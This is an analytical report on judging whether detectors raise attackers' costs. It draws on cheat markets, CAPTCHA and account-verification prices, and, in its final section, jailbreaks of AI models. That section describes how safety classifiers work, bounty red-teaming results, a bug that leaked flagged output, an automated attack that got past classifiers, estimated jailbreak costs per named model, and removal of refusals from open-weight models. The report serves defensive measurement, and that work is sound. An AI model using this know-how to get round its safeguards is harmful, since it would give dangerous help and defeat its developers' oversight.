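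The test files dated from 2019 and 2020, years before the language model's training ended, so it may have known about some of them. To check this, the researchers had a model write rules from malware first seen in 2026, and the rules caught 93.9% of 589 other malware files from that year. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the catch rate. The check doesn't show whether the rules would still work after a year, and it included no new legitimate files, so it couldn't measure a current false-positive rate.

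Saul and colleagues didn't time the work, so their results don't show how much faster a defender could release an update. Automated rule writing would probably help less than it seems to, because building the content took only three of the 20 hours in the slow release described earlier. Saul and colleagues also mention a projection that AI tools will increase the scale and sophistication of malware campaigns, but don't measure how much faster those tools let attackers retool.

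Attackers could still benefit if AI sped up both sides equally. Suppose a defender using detector B takes 4 hours to notice an attack and 14 hours to release a response. An attacker who earns $270 an hour makes $4,860 in that time, $140 less than the $5,000 cost of retooling. If AI halves both the retooling cost and the release time, but the defender still takes 4 hours to notice the attack, the attacker spends $2,500, earns $2,970 in 11 hours and profits by $470. The defender would also have to notice the attack within about two hours to make it unprofitable again.

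## Checking whether attackers' costs have risen

Once a detector has been running for a while, the defender will want to know whether evading it has become more expensive for real attackers, as the paid testers' results suggested it would. Attackers don't publish what they spend, but many buy what they need from specialists who advertise openly, so the defender can track what these services charge and how often they stop working. The defender can also track how many attacks still arrive and whether attackers have moved to other targets. All of these can change for reasons unrelated to the detector.

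### What the price of an evasion service includes

Suppose a seller spends U a month keeping a service working, has N subscribers, and pays s to serve each one. The lowest price that covers the seller's costs is

U/N + s

If U is $20,000, N is 400 and s is $5, the price has to be at least $55 a month. If a better detector doubled the upkeep, the minimum would rise to $105. But if the number of subscribers also doubled, the minimum would still be $55, so the seller's costs can rise a lot without the price changing.

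Sellers may also charge more than this minimum when they have few rivals or when buyers are keen. The amount sold helps to separate the causes of a price rise, because people usually buy less when sellers' rising costs push the price up and buy more when rising demand does.

Even a falling price can be good news. When a bank delays large transfers, for example, criminals will pay less for stolen passwords.

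### Game cheats and the strength of anti-cheat software

In *Anti-Cheat*, Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied 80 websites, most of them in Europe and North America, that sell cheats for online shooting games. The typical cheat aims the player's gun and shows where opponents are hiding. Buyers subscribe for $10 to $240 a month and often pay by credit card, because selling cheats isn't a crime in most countries. Many sites have a status page that lists which cheats currently work.

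Assuming that between 0.7% and 4% of visitors buy something, the researchers estimated that these sites have 30,000 to 174,000 customers a month and earn $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year. The method is rough, since it estimated that one site had sold at most 3,699 cheats for a single game in 19 months, while payment records from a lawsuit showed 5,848.

One study scored the anti-cheat software of 11 popular games using 14 tests, most of which imitated something a cheat has to do, such as altering the game's files or inserting code into the running game. It ran the tests in each game's menu and during matches, and recorded whether the software blocked the attempt, crashed the game or banned the player. Games ranked higher if their software caught more of the tests and responded more severely.

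They then averaged the price of cheats for each game across 21 sites, and tracked nine sites' status pages for 37 days to measure uptime, the share of time a cheat was available. In the table, 1.1 is the strongest rank.

| Game | Anti-cheat rank | Average uptime of cheats | Cheats followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valorant | 1.1 | 50% | 17 |
| Fortnite | 1.2 | 70% | 29 |
| Battlefield 2042 | 2.1 | 88% | 9 |
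| Rainbow Six Siege | 2.2 | 83% | 16 |
| The Finals | 2.3 | 83% | 17 |
| Overwatch 2 | 2.4 | 74% | 10 |
| Apex Legends | 2.5 | 77% | 25 |
| Call of Duty: Warzone | 2.6 | 72% | 15 |
| Counter-Strike 2 | 3.1 | 86% | 11 |
| Team Fortress 2 | 3.1 | 100% | 1 |
| Battlefield 1 | 3.2 | 98% | 3 |

Cheats for games with stronger anti-cheat software tended to be more expensive, with a correlation of 0.948 between the software's strength and the average price of a cheat. They also tended to be out of action more often, with a correlation of −0.765 between strength and uptime. Price had a correlation of −0.101 with the number of players and 0.443 with the age of the game. Collins and colleagues counted only correlations above 0.5 as significant, so they reported no link with either. They found cheats on sale for every game, including Valorant.

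The link with price is strong even for a sample of 11 games. The correlation with uptime is −0.765, but the trend reverses among the six games in the middle of the ranking, where the better-defended ones tended to have cheats with higher uptime. The overall pattern comes from Valorant and Fortnite at one end and the three weakest games at the other.

The finding that popularity doesn't matter is even weaker. With 11 games, a measured correlation of −0.101 is consistent with a true value from about −0.66 to 0.53. Popularity may also push the price both up and down, because more players bring more demand but also more subscribers to share the upkeep.

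The correlation of 0.443 between cheat price and game age looks like a misprint. Collins and colleagues give the correlation between age and anti-cheat strength as −0.297. If price and strength correlate at 0.948, and all the figures cover the same games, the correlation between price and age can't be higher than about 0.02. A missing minus sign would explain the discrepancy, and would mean that cheats for newer games tend to cost more. With either sign, the correlation is weaker than 0.5.

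Averaging prices across sites could also distort the comparison between games. One site charged $13.80 a month on average and another $128.02. If mostly expensive sites sell cheats for the best-defended games, the average price for those games will be higher even if no site charges extra for them. Comparing prices for different games on the same site would settle this.

### What downtime adds to the price

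A $100-a-month cheat that works half the time costs $200 for each month of use, so price and uptime are more informative together. But buyers can often avoid the downtime by switching sellers or paying for two subscriptions. For every game except Rainbow Six Siege, at least one of the cheats that the researchers followed worked throughout the 37 days.

Defenders can also use downtime as a nearly direct measure of how long attackers take to retool. After one small update to The Finals, half of the tracked cheats went down within a day. A larger update a few days later mentioned changes to the anti-cheat policy, and five cheats went offline for two to seven days.

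Sellers write the status pages themselves and have a reason to exaggerate. They may also be mistaken, because they will think a cheat is undetected if the game company delays bans. A defender can check the pages' claims by buying a few subscriptions.

### What carries over to learned detectors

Most of the defences in this study check files, block suspicious programs, and run with deep access to the player's computer, rather than using learned classifiers. Collins and colleagues deliberately left out learned detectors that run on the game company's servers and look for unusual play. Two of the lowest-ranked games, Counter-Strike 2 and Battlefield 1, reportedly rely on such server-side analysis, so the ranking may undervalue their defences. Cheats for these games had uptimes of 86% and 98%, which suggests that server-side analysis wasn't stopping sellers, though cheaters may have lost their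 accounts because of it.

The method carries over well. A defender can score a defence without looking at the market, then check whether prices and uptime change with the score. Buyers of any evasion service will also probably pay more when the seller has to work harder to keep it running.

The size of the effect may not carry over to learned detectors of behaviour, because they can hurt cheaters in another way. According to Collins and colleagues, many aimbots now imitate a natural player's aim so that other players and AI don't notice them. If a cheat that aims like a person wins fewer matches, the detector has lowered the value of cheating, and the price of the cheat might stay the same or even fall.

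The study also compares different games at a single point in time, so it can't show that strengthening a particular game's defences would raise the price of its cheats. *Watching the Watchers*, a 2025 talk by Collins, Muench and Chothia, describes a change that would make a good test. Some games now give each player's copy a different internal layout and change it periodically, so cheat developers must either build a version for every copy or write a more sophisticated cheat that works on all of them. Both take a lot of time, according to the talk, but it gives no cheat prices from before and after the change.

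### Older evidence: CAPTCHAs

There are several years of data on the price of solving CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that a website asks visitors to type to prove they are human. In *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) studied the companies that solve them for spammers.

Some sellers wrote software to read the letters, but the defenders had largely defeated it. The owner of one solving company told the researchers that writing such software was "a big waste of time." The researchers considered a hypothetical program that cost $10,000 to write and was right 30% of the time. It would have to produce 20 million correct answers before it became cheaper than paying people 50 cents per thousand, and websites could change their CAPTCHAs long before that. After someone published a program that could read the letters used by reCaptcha, a popular service, reCaptcha changed them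 within about six weeks.

So the companies hired people instead. In 2007 workers could earn as much as $10 for a thousand solutions. By mid-2008 a typical offer was $1.50, a year later it was $1, and by 2010 it was often 75 cents. Wages fell because employers had moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam and competed with each other on price, not because CAPTCHAs had become easier to read. Wages stayed low afterwards. When the security company F5 later had someone work for one of these services, the pay was about 40 cents per thousand.

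The price of solving a CAPTCHA depended more on the seller than on the CAPTCHA. Eight services charged between $1 and $20 per thousand for the same mix of CAPTCHAs, and the most expensive was about as fast and accurate as one that charged $1. Some sellers could charge more because they had tied their service to a popular program for creating accounts in bulk. For one such program, an independent developer wrote an add-on that let users switch to a cheaper service, which cut the cost of solving by more than 90%.

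Two of the eight CAPTCHA-solving services closed during the study. The researchers suspected that cheaper rivals had driven them out. The two had charged $5 and $6.60 per thousand CAPTCHAs, and customers could still pay $1 elsewhere. A website that had just released a harder CAPTCHA might have taken credit for the closures even if its change had nothing to do with them.

The blog post *Economics of CAPTCHA* (2010) quotes Motoyama and colleagues' view that CAPTCHAs become less effective over time but still add "friction to the attacker's business model", which reduces the need for more burdensome defences. Paying a dollar per thousand solved CAPTCHAs matters to an attacker who earns a tenth of a cent per account, but not to one who earns a dollar per account.

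### Older evidence: phone-verified accounts

*Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, 2014) has the best evidence that prices change with a defence over time. Google required people opening some accounts to enter a code sent to their phone, which made bulk accounts much more expensive. Sellers asked $85 to $500 per thousand phone-verified Google accounts, compared with $5 to $8 per thousand for Mail.ru or Yahoo accounts.

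The researchers followed the public prices of 14 sellers and bought accounts from some of them. During the study, sellers found that they could get free internet phone numbers for little more than the cost of solving CAPTCHAs, and at one point a single CAPTCHA was enough for 25 accounts. The price of phone-verified accounts fell by 30% to 40%. In January, Google blocked some of these numbers and limited others to one account each, and the price returned to its earlier level.

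Thomas and colleagues recommend watching prices as an early warning that a defence is failing. They bought accounts again in April to see how the sellers had responded to Google's action. The share of purchased accounts that had used numbers from one phone company had fallen from 80% before Google acted to 12%. Sellers had moved to other sources of numbers, including internet phone services that the researchers hadn't seen before. The price had recovered, so the new sources were presumably more expensive, but the sellers were still selling accounts.

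The purchases also showed that a list price can understate what a buyer pays for usable accounts. All the accounts worked on delivery, but Google had disabled 68% of the first batch within a month. At that rate, a buyer who paid $85 per thousand accounts would have paid about $266 for every thousand that lasted a month. If Google had disabled accounts sooner, that cost would have risen even if the advertised price had stayed the same.

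### How regulation and elections move prices

Many websites now verify new accounts by text message, and vendors with large banks of SIM cards sell the codes. Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, a paper in the journal *Science*, built an index that tracks the daily price of a verification in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025:

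| Country | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

A verification in Japan cost 49 times as much as one in the UK. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require buyers to show photo identification. Platforms largely use the same detectors in Japan and the UK, so better detection is unlikely to explain the price difference.

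In the earlier invented example, a bulk spammer earned 27 cents per attempt after paying for the message. At that rate, the spammer would recover the price of a British number with the first message but would need 19 messages to recover the price of a Japanese one. A detector that closed accounts after ten messages would therefore make Japanese numbers unprofitable and hardly affect British ones. The spammer would use British numbers wherever recipients couldn't tell the difference.

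How prices respond to demand also depends on whether users can see where an account was registered. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a verification rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but the researchers found no such link on Facebook or Instagram. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so anyone who wants to look local has to buy a local number, but a Facebook account registered in one country can post about an election in another. The researchers take the rises as a sign of demand from people running influence campaigns. They couldn't see who the buyers were, but the difference between the platforms fits that explanation. If WhatsApp had released a new detector a month before one of these elections, it could easily have mistaken the rise for the detector's effect.

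The law can also remove a product from the market. After Russia banned registering accounts on behalf of others, vendors stopped selling verifications with Russian numbers in September 2025. They still sold numbers from other countries, so the cost rose only for attackers who needed to look Russian. The UK passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025. Its effect will be easier to judge than the price gap between Japan and the UK, because the index includes prices from before the law.

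According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the index weights each price by the number of verifications on offer, so it can rise even when no vendor has changed a price. Suppose vendors list 900 verifications at 10 cents and 100 at 50 cents, for an average of 14 cents. If customers buy 800 of the cheap ones, the average rises to 30 cents.

Vendors also use one SIM card for hundreds of platforms. They recover the card's cost from popular platforms such as Facebook and Telegram, then sell verifications for the rest at whatever extra profit they can get. A change at a large platform can therefore affect the price for a small one.

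Quality also varies between providers. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large provider and more than 90% with another. If a buyer paid 26 cents for every attempt, whether or not it worked, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first provider and 29 cents from the second. When a platform rejects more numbers, the cost per working account rises even if the listed price stays the same.

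### Attack volume

A drop in attacks is the most obvious sign that costs have risen, but a defender's own count includes only the attacks that the detector catches. Suppose flagged messages fall from 10,000 to 4,000 a day, while harmful messages that get through rise from 1,000 to 6,000. The defender sees a 60% drop in attacks, but the total has barely changed and six times as many now succeed.

Having experts label a random sample of the messages that passed would expose this. If the service handles a million messages a day, a sample of 3,000 would contain about three harmful messages before the change and about 18 after it. Complaints and fraud losses are another check. They don't depend on the detector, but they arrive late.

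A rise in volume isn't necessarily bad either, since a spammer may send more messages to make up for a smaller share getting through. The number of attempts per success is a better sign of cost than the total number of attempts.

### Displacement

When attacks on one target become less profitable, some attackers switch targets or methods instead of stopping. Criminologists call this displacement. *Displacing big data*, by Hutchings, Pastrana and Clayton, lists six things that online offenders can change: location, time, target, method, the people involved, and the type of crime.

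They describe how this happened with fraudulent airline tickets. Criminals used to buy most of them with stolen credit cards. As fraud detection improved, they began taking over customers' loyalty-point accounts, tricking travel agencies into revealing their booking-system passwords, and breaking into business accounts. An airline that tracked only stolen cards would have seen its fraud detection as a clear success.

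Others kept using cards but chose weaker targets. Offenders advised each other to buy from small travel agencies that couldn't afford fraud detection. Small companies are also less able to absorb the losses, and some family-run ones went out of business. Better detectors at large companies may have contributed to this, though Hutchings and colleagues don't measure how much fraud moved from large companies to small ones.

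Some criminals kept targeting the same victim and changed only what the detector looked at. They had been booking one-way flights shortly before departure, and one-way bookings became a warning sign. They then added return flights that nobody intended to use, which cost them nothing because they weren't paying. This shows that the signal was easy to change. Treating last-minute bookings as suspicious would be harder to get round, but it would also inconvenience honest travellers in a hurry.

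An attacker may leave long before an attack becomes unprofitable. In the invented example, detector B cut the attacker's profit from $242 an hour to $15. If attacking another company's users would bring a profit of $50 an hour, the attacker would switch to them. The company using B would benefit, but if successful attacks fell by 400 an hour there and rose by 300 at the other company, the total would fall by only 100 an hour.

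Court cases can have the same effect. Bungie, which makes Destiny 2, sued several cheat sellers. Collins and colleagues found that only one of the sites still sold a cheat for Destiny 2, but all of them still sold cheats for other games. Destiny 2 players benefited, but not because of the anti-cheat software.

### A checklist

Each of the common explanations tends to leave a different pattern:

| Explanation | Price of evasion | Amount sold | Time to repair after an update | Attacks on other targets |
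|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion costs more | Up | Down | Often longer | May rise later |
| Demand has risen | Up | Up | No change | Often up as well |
| A vendor has closed | Up if few rivals remain | Down at first | No change for the others | Little change |
| Attackers have moved | Flat or down | Down | No change | Up |

Real cases can combine several of these, and attackers often move because evasion has become more expensive. A defender can work through the following checks:

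1. **Start before the release.** Record prices, downtime and attack volume for a few months, so there is something to compare with.
2. **Price what the attacker actually gets.** Follow the same products from the same sellers. Buy a few, and calculate the cost of one that works and lasts.
3. **Compare with similar services.** If the price also rose on platforms that changed nothing, look for a common cause, such as a new law or the price of SIM cards.
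4. **Check the calendar.** Elections, holidays and new game releases can all raise demand. Sales figures are rarely available, but sellers' stock and website traffic give some idea.
5. **Find out why a seller closed.** A lawsuit or a cheaper rival says nothing about the detector. If the remaining sellers also take longer to recover from updates, the detector is a more likely cause.
6. **Look for the attackers elsewhere.** This includes the company's own call centre and other products, as well as smaller competitors, who may share figures through an industry body.
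7. **Estimate the attacks that get through,** using a random sample and victims' losses.
8. **Check again after three months,** because sellers may have found a new source by then, as the sellers of Google accounts did.

Suppose a platform releases a detector and the price of a thousand fake accounts rises from $100 to $150. On similar platforms it rises from $100 to $130, so $30 of the $50 increase probably has a common cause, and the price is only about 15% higher than it would otherwise have been (150/130 ≈ 1.15). Sellers used to recover from an update in two days and now take five. In a random sample, a third fewer harmful messages get through, and a smaller competitor reports more spam than before. The detector has probably raised attackers' costs, though by much less than the 50% rise in price suggests, and some of the spam has moved to the competitor.

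## Applying the method to classifiers that guard AI models

AI companies train their chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, such as questions about making a biological weapon, but people keep finding ways around this training, called jailbreaks. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a non-expert who wants to make a weapon needs detailed, correct answers at many steps and usually can't tell which answers are wrong. A jailbreak that works only once is therefore of little use to them.

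Some developers put machine-learning detectors around their AI models. The people who try to evade these detectors resemble phishers in some ways, but their costs and rewards differ enough that parts of the earlier calculation have to change.

### How the classifiers work

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used two classifiers. One checks what the user sends. The other checks the model's answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway, so Anthropic doesn't have to withhold each answer until it is complete.

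To train the classifiers, they wrote a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not discuss. The rules for chemical weapons allow it to explain high-school chemistry but not to help someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote examples of allowed and forbidden questions and answers. Software translated and paraphrased them and added known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifiers could also learn from disguised examples. To cover a new danger, the company can edit the rules and generate new training data, which takes much less time than collecting and labelling examples.

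### Thousands of hours of testing

Anthropic then paid outsiders to attack a prototype, a practice known as red-teaming. It invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, and about 183 took an active part. Each tried to find a single technique that would make the prototype answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for a bounty of up to $15,000. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

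The participants worked for an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, but when Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report answered more than five. They also found that the best reports had mostly exploited the grading, for example by earning points with very long answers, and were probably less helpful than their scores implied.

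One report did seem to succeed. A programming error had let through up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier flagged an answer. Testers who attacked only the classifier would have missed this error.

Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, about $20 per estimated hour. Sharma and colleagues accept that people with a stronger incentive might find better attacks.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it too strict to use. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations and raised computing costs by 23.7%. It blocked 95% of a large set of software-generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. But the bounty hunters never attacked this version, so the 2025 paper doesn't measure how much human effort it takes to evade a usable detector.

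### A cheaper successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, fill much of that gap. Further testing had shown that classifiers that check only the question or only the answer miss some harmful conversations. They replaced these two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the question. This increased compute by 50%, so they split the work into two stages. A classifier that uses little compute checks everything and passes anything suspicious to one that uses more. A false alarm at the first stage leads only to a second check, so the first threshold can be low.

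In the final version, the first stage is a "probe", a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model already computes while writing its answer. It takes almost no extra computation. On real traffic in December 2025, it sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage.

In the table, a "high-risk bypass" is a technique that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

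| System | Red-team queries | High-risk bypasses | Bypasses per 1,000 queries | Computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

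The new design clearly uses much less computing, but how much it reduces refusals depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the new design accounts for a reduction of about a third.

The evidence that the final system is harder to bypass is weaker, because it depends on a single bypass. If the final system had been as easy to bypass as the first one, testers would have found about 3.7 bypasses in 198,000 queries on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

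Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning one that answered all eight questions. But they also define a universal jailbreak as one that works consistently on a majority of the questions, and the single bypass answered at least six. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty programme that finds none has therefore tested the system only against the skill and patience of its participants.

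The testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and the one who found the bypass spent 30. At the $60 an hour used earlier, that is about $104,000 for the whole group and $1,800 for the successful tester. An attacker of ordinary skill can't know in advance whether an idea will work, so their cost is closer to $104,000. An unusually skilled attacker, or a buyer who knows whom to hire, may pay only $1,800.

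### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models from many developers, uses a simpler measure, the time its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. Jailbreaking the first took 10 minutes because the testers could use a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and required a new technique. Both jailbreaks were for biological misuse and worked about equally well.

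This is roughly a forty-fold increase, but at $60 an hour it raises the price from $10 to about $420. The AI Security Institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did. It had also found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, calls time "a pretty rough metric" in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*. His figures vary as much within one model as between the two models in the comparison. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different developers took from 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the improvements to money and effort spent on safeguards, because more capable models were only slightly harder to break.

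Newer figures are scattered. In May, Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That can't be compared directly with the seven hours for biology on another model, but it suggests that at least one developer now has safeguards for more than biology. The institute's list of posts for 2026 doesn't include a second trends report to update the comparison.

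FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures attackers' effort in dollars instead of hours. Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into parts, wrote software that recombined them, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), they estimate what an attacker with this software would spend to find a technique that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or hacking.

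| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for all areas, $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found below about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found below about $14,000 |

FAR.AI warns that these figures measure how hard it is to find an attack with its own software, and are not market prices. It deliberately imitated a low-effort attacker. For some models, experts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

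### What an automated attack does to the measure

In February 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, an automated attack got past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers for about $330 and 660,000 queries, and past OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 for about $210 and 800,000 queries.

The same Anthropic defence had withstood more than 3,700 hours of human red-teaming with only one fully successful attack. Those hours showed how hard the classifiers were to beat by hand, but little about what an automated attack would cost. The cost of running the automated attack is also misleading, because it leaves out months of research. If those months came to 1,000 hours at $60 an hour, the first success would cost about $60,000 and later ones a few hundred dollars each. Even with the institute's help, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce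 the attack. Few people could have repeated it at the time, though anyone with the working software could have.

The number of queries may be a more useful measure here because the defender can act on it. The institute ran its attack from accounts the companies had agreed not to ban, and says standard accounts would probably have lost access.

If half of the 660,000 queries set off the classifier and the company closes an account after 100 flags, the attacker would use up 3,300 accounts. These would cost $3,300 at $1 each, ten times the reported cost, or $33,000 at $10 each, a hundred times the reported cost. The limit would rarely affect ordinary users. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, someone who sent 10,000 requests would expect about five flags. Chemists and biologists would get more, since Sharma and colleagues found that wrong refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions, so the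 company would need a way to review their accounts by hand.

The institute recommends this kind of monitoring across many queries because a defence that judges one exchange at a time struggles against the attack. The monitoring resembles the detection of related queries described earlier. It is less effective against a skilled person. Cunningham and colleagues' testers sent about 114 queries an hour, so the one who found the bypass in 30 hours would have sent about 3,400 at that pace. Even if half of those set off flags, the tester would lose 17 accounts to the limit.

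### Rapid response

Since no classifier has stopped every expert, developers also need to quickly block the jailbreaks that get through. In 2024 Peng and colleagues proposed rapid response, in which the defender generates new detection content from a few observed jailbreaks. A developer can use a language model to write many variations on a jailbreak and train a classifier on them, so that the classifier also blocks versions nobody has tried yet. Sharma and colleagues produced part of their training data in a similar way, by giving a model descriptions of known techniques and asking it for new attacks.

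Rapid response shortens the time a jailbreak keeps working. How much this raises an attacker's costs depends on how long they need the model's help. Suppose each jailbreak takes 30 hours of work to find, costing $1,800, and a project needs the model's help over 60 days. If jailbreaks last 30 days, the attacker needs two, for $3,600. If they last three days, the attacker needs 20, for $36,000 and 600 hours of work. But an attacker who can ask every question in one afternoon and save the answers needs only one jailbreak, however quickly the developer responds.

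Some evidence suggests that continued help from a model is important. In the AI Security Institute's studies of laboratory work, novices who used a model more during an experiment were more likely to succeed. But people who were already doing well may have asked more questions, so this doesn't prove that cutting off their access would have stopped them.

Developers already work this way to some extent. The institute says some safeguards have improved partly because universal jailbreaks are found and fixed faster. After it disclosed its automated attack, Anthropic and OpenAI both developed measures against it, though the institute doesn't report in its post how long this took. The institute also warns that fixing the classifier may not be enough, because the attack is a general method that can produce new jailbreaks. Content generated from a few examples works best when new jailbreaks resemble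 earlier ones.

Rapid response also can't begin until the developer knows about a jailbreak. Unlike a phishing victim, who may complain, a person who gets a useful answer about a weapon won't report it. Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes obstacles for outside researchers who find jailbreaks. Companies have inconsistent reporting channels, some confidentiality agreements prevent publication, and looking for harmful answers breaks the companies' terms of use. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, but says companies still dispute how serious its findings are.

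Companies can learn from each other's cases, as members of the phishing-report groups do. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses, including jailbreaks, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing*. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that the forum has also released a first common framework for rating how serious jailbreaks of a model's hacking safeguards are. An agreed rating could reduce the arguments that Gleave describes and help developers decide which reports need a response within hours.

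### Where the economics differ

The break-even window assumes an attacker who earns money from every success and stops when the money doesn't cover the cost. A person who wants to cause mass harm may earn nothing. Like the high-value attackers discussed earlier, such a person might spend almost any amount on one success, so the developer can't make the attack unprofitable. The person stops when they reach the limit of their money, skill, time or patience, or get caught. The developer therefore needs to know how much effort such people are prepared to make, which is much harder to observe than the price of a stolen password.

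Once someone publishes a jailbreak, the retooling cost can also fall to nothing for everyone else. Many people look for jailbreaks out of curiosity or for recognition and post them for free. FAR.AI says that some of the building blocks in its successful attacks would take about fifteen minutes to find with a web search. The developer can search the web too, so it should notice a public jailbreak quickly. A private one may cost its owner $1,800 and keep working for months.

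Attackers who disguise a request to evade a classifier may get worse answers from the model, a loss that isn't counted in hours or dollars. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on a set of difficult science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly without a jailbreak, 49% with one of them and 32.3% with the other. The drop in accuracy matters most to novices, who can't spot the errors.

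The capability loss that jailbreaks cause may be shrinking. PulseAugur's *Advanced jailbreaks show minimal capability loss in frontier AI models*, an automated summary of a 2026 paper by Zhu and colleagues, reports that models lose little ability under the most sophisticated jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues had already warned that attackers could probably find techniques that weaken models less, since the two they measured differed so much.

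### Weaker safeguards and open weights

An attacker who can't break one model can try another. A developer can therefore raise an attacker's costs only up to the cost of breaking the next-best model, plus whatever the attacker loses by using a less capable one. On FAR.AI's figures, raising the price of a jailbreak from $14,000 to $140,000 would do little to protect the public if attackers could still break a similarly useful model for $58.

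Open-weight models lower the limit further. Their developers publish the models' internal numbers, called weights, so anyone can run a copy. The AI Security Institute notes that people can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals and switch off any classifier around it. The developer can't cut off these users by closing their accounts, or repair copies already on other people's machines.

These models are somewhat behind the best closed ones. In its 2025 report, the institute used outside data to estimate the gap at four to eight months. In 2026 it tested hacking ability and found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap in hacking ability had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

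The gap makes safeguards useful even if they only delay access. The institute calls this period an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and companies can prepare for a capability before it becomes cheap and widely available. If a closed model with strong safeguards gains a dangerous ability in January and an open-weight model matches it in June, the safeguards can delay misuse by up to five months. If a poorly protected closed model catches up in March, the maximum delay falls to two months, and any time when someone has a working jailbreak reduces it further.

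Developers might extend the delay by removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight models, which would leave less for an attacker to unlock. The institute tested this on models that work with proteins and found that it was effective and selective, but that the protection wouldn't necessarily survive fine-tuning, in which someone trains the published model further on their own data. An attacker would then need data and computing power instead of a jailbreak.

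### From jailbreak effort to estimated risk

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm to expect, and it can't work that out from the figure of seven hours alone. Some researchers therefore build a safety case, which the institute defines as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. In May 2025 the institute announced an example by Clymer and colleagues, which covers safeguards against misuse and uses the effort needed for a jailbreak to estimate risk.

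The numbers below are invented to show how such a calculation can work. Suppose 1,000 people a year want to use a model for an attack. Of these, 900 would give up within an hour, 90 would keep trying for up to 20 hours, and 10 would keep trying for 200 hours. Each person who gets the model's help raises the chance of a successful attack by 0.1 percentage points.

| Time needed for a jailbreak | People who get help | Extra attacks expected per year |
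|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1,000 | 1 |
| 7 hours | 100 | 0.1 |
| 30 hours | 10 | 0.01 |

The calculation can also include response time. Suppose a jailbreak takes 30 hours to find, but somebody posts one that works for a tenth of the year. Everyone who tries during that time succeeds, so the year's total rises from 10 people to about 109, and the expected number of attacks rises to about 0.11. If the developer blocks the jailbreak within four days, the expected number is about 0.02. A company could recalculate the risk each time it learned of a new jailbreak and decide in advance what level would make it restrict the model.

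Sharma and colleagues made a related estimate for a process with many steps. Based on their most successful tester, they assumed that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and a 40% chance of getting a partial one. In the simplest version, where every step needs a detailed answer, an attacker completes ten steps 0.6% of the time. They concluded that classifiers could reduce the help an attacker gets by several orders of magnitude.

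That conclusion depends on how much a partial answer helps the attacker. If a partial answer gives the attacker a 50% chance of completing the step, the attacker gets through all ten steps about 11% of the time, eighteen times as often. Sharma and colleagues describe their model as illustrative and point out that it treats the steps as independent and equally difficult. An attacker could also look up a missing step elsewhere, or keep trying until the model answers.

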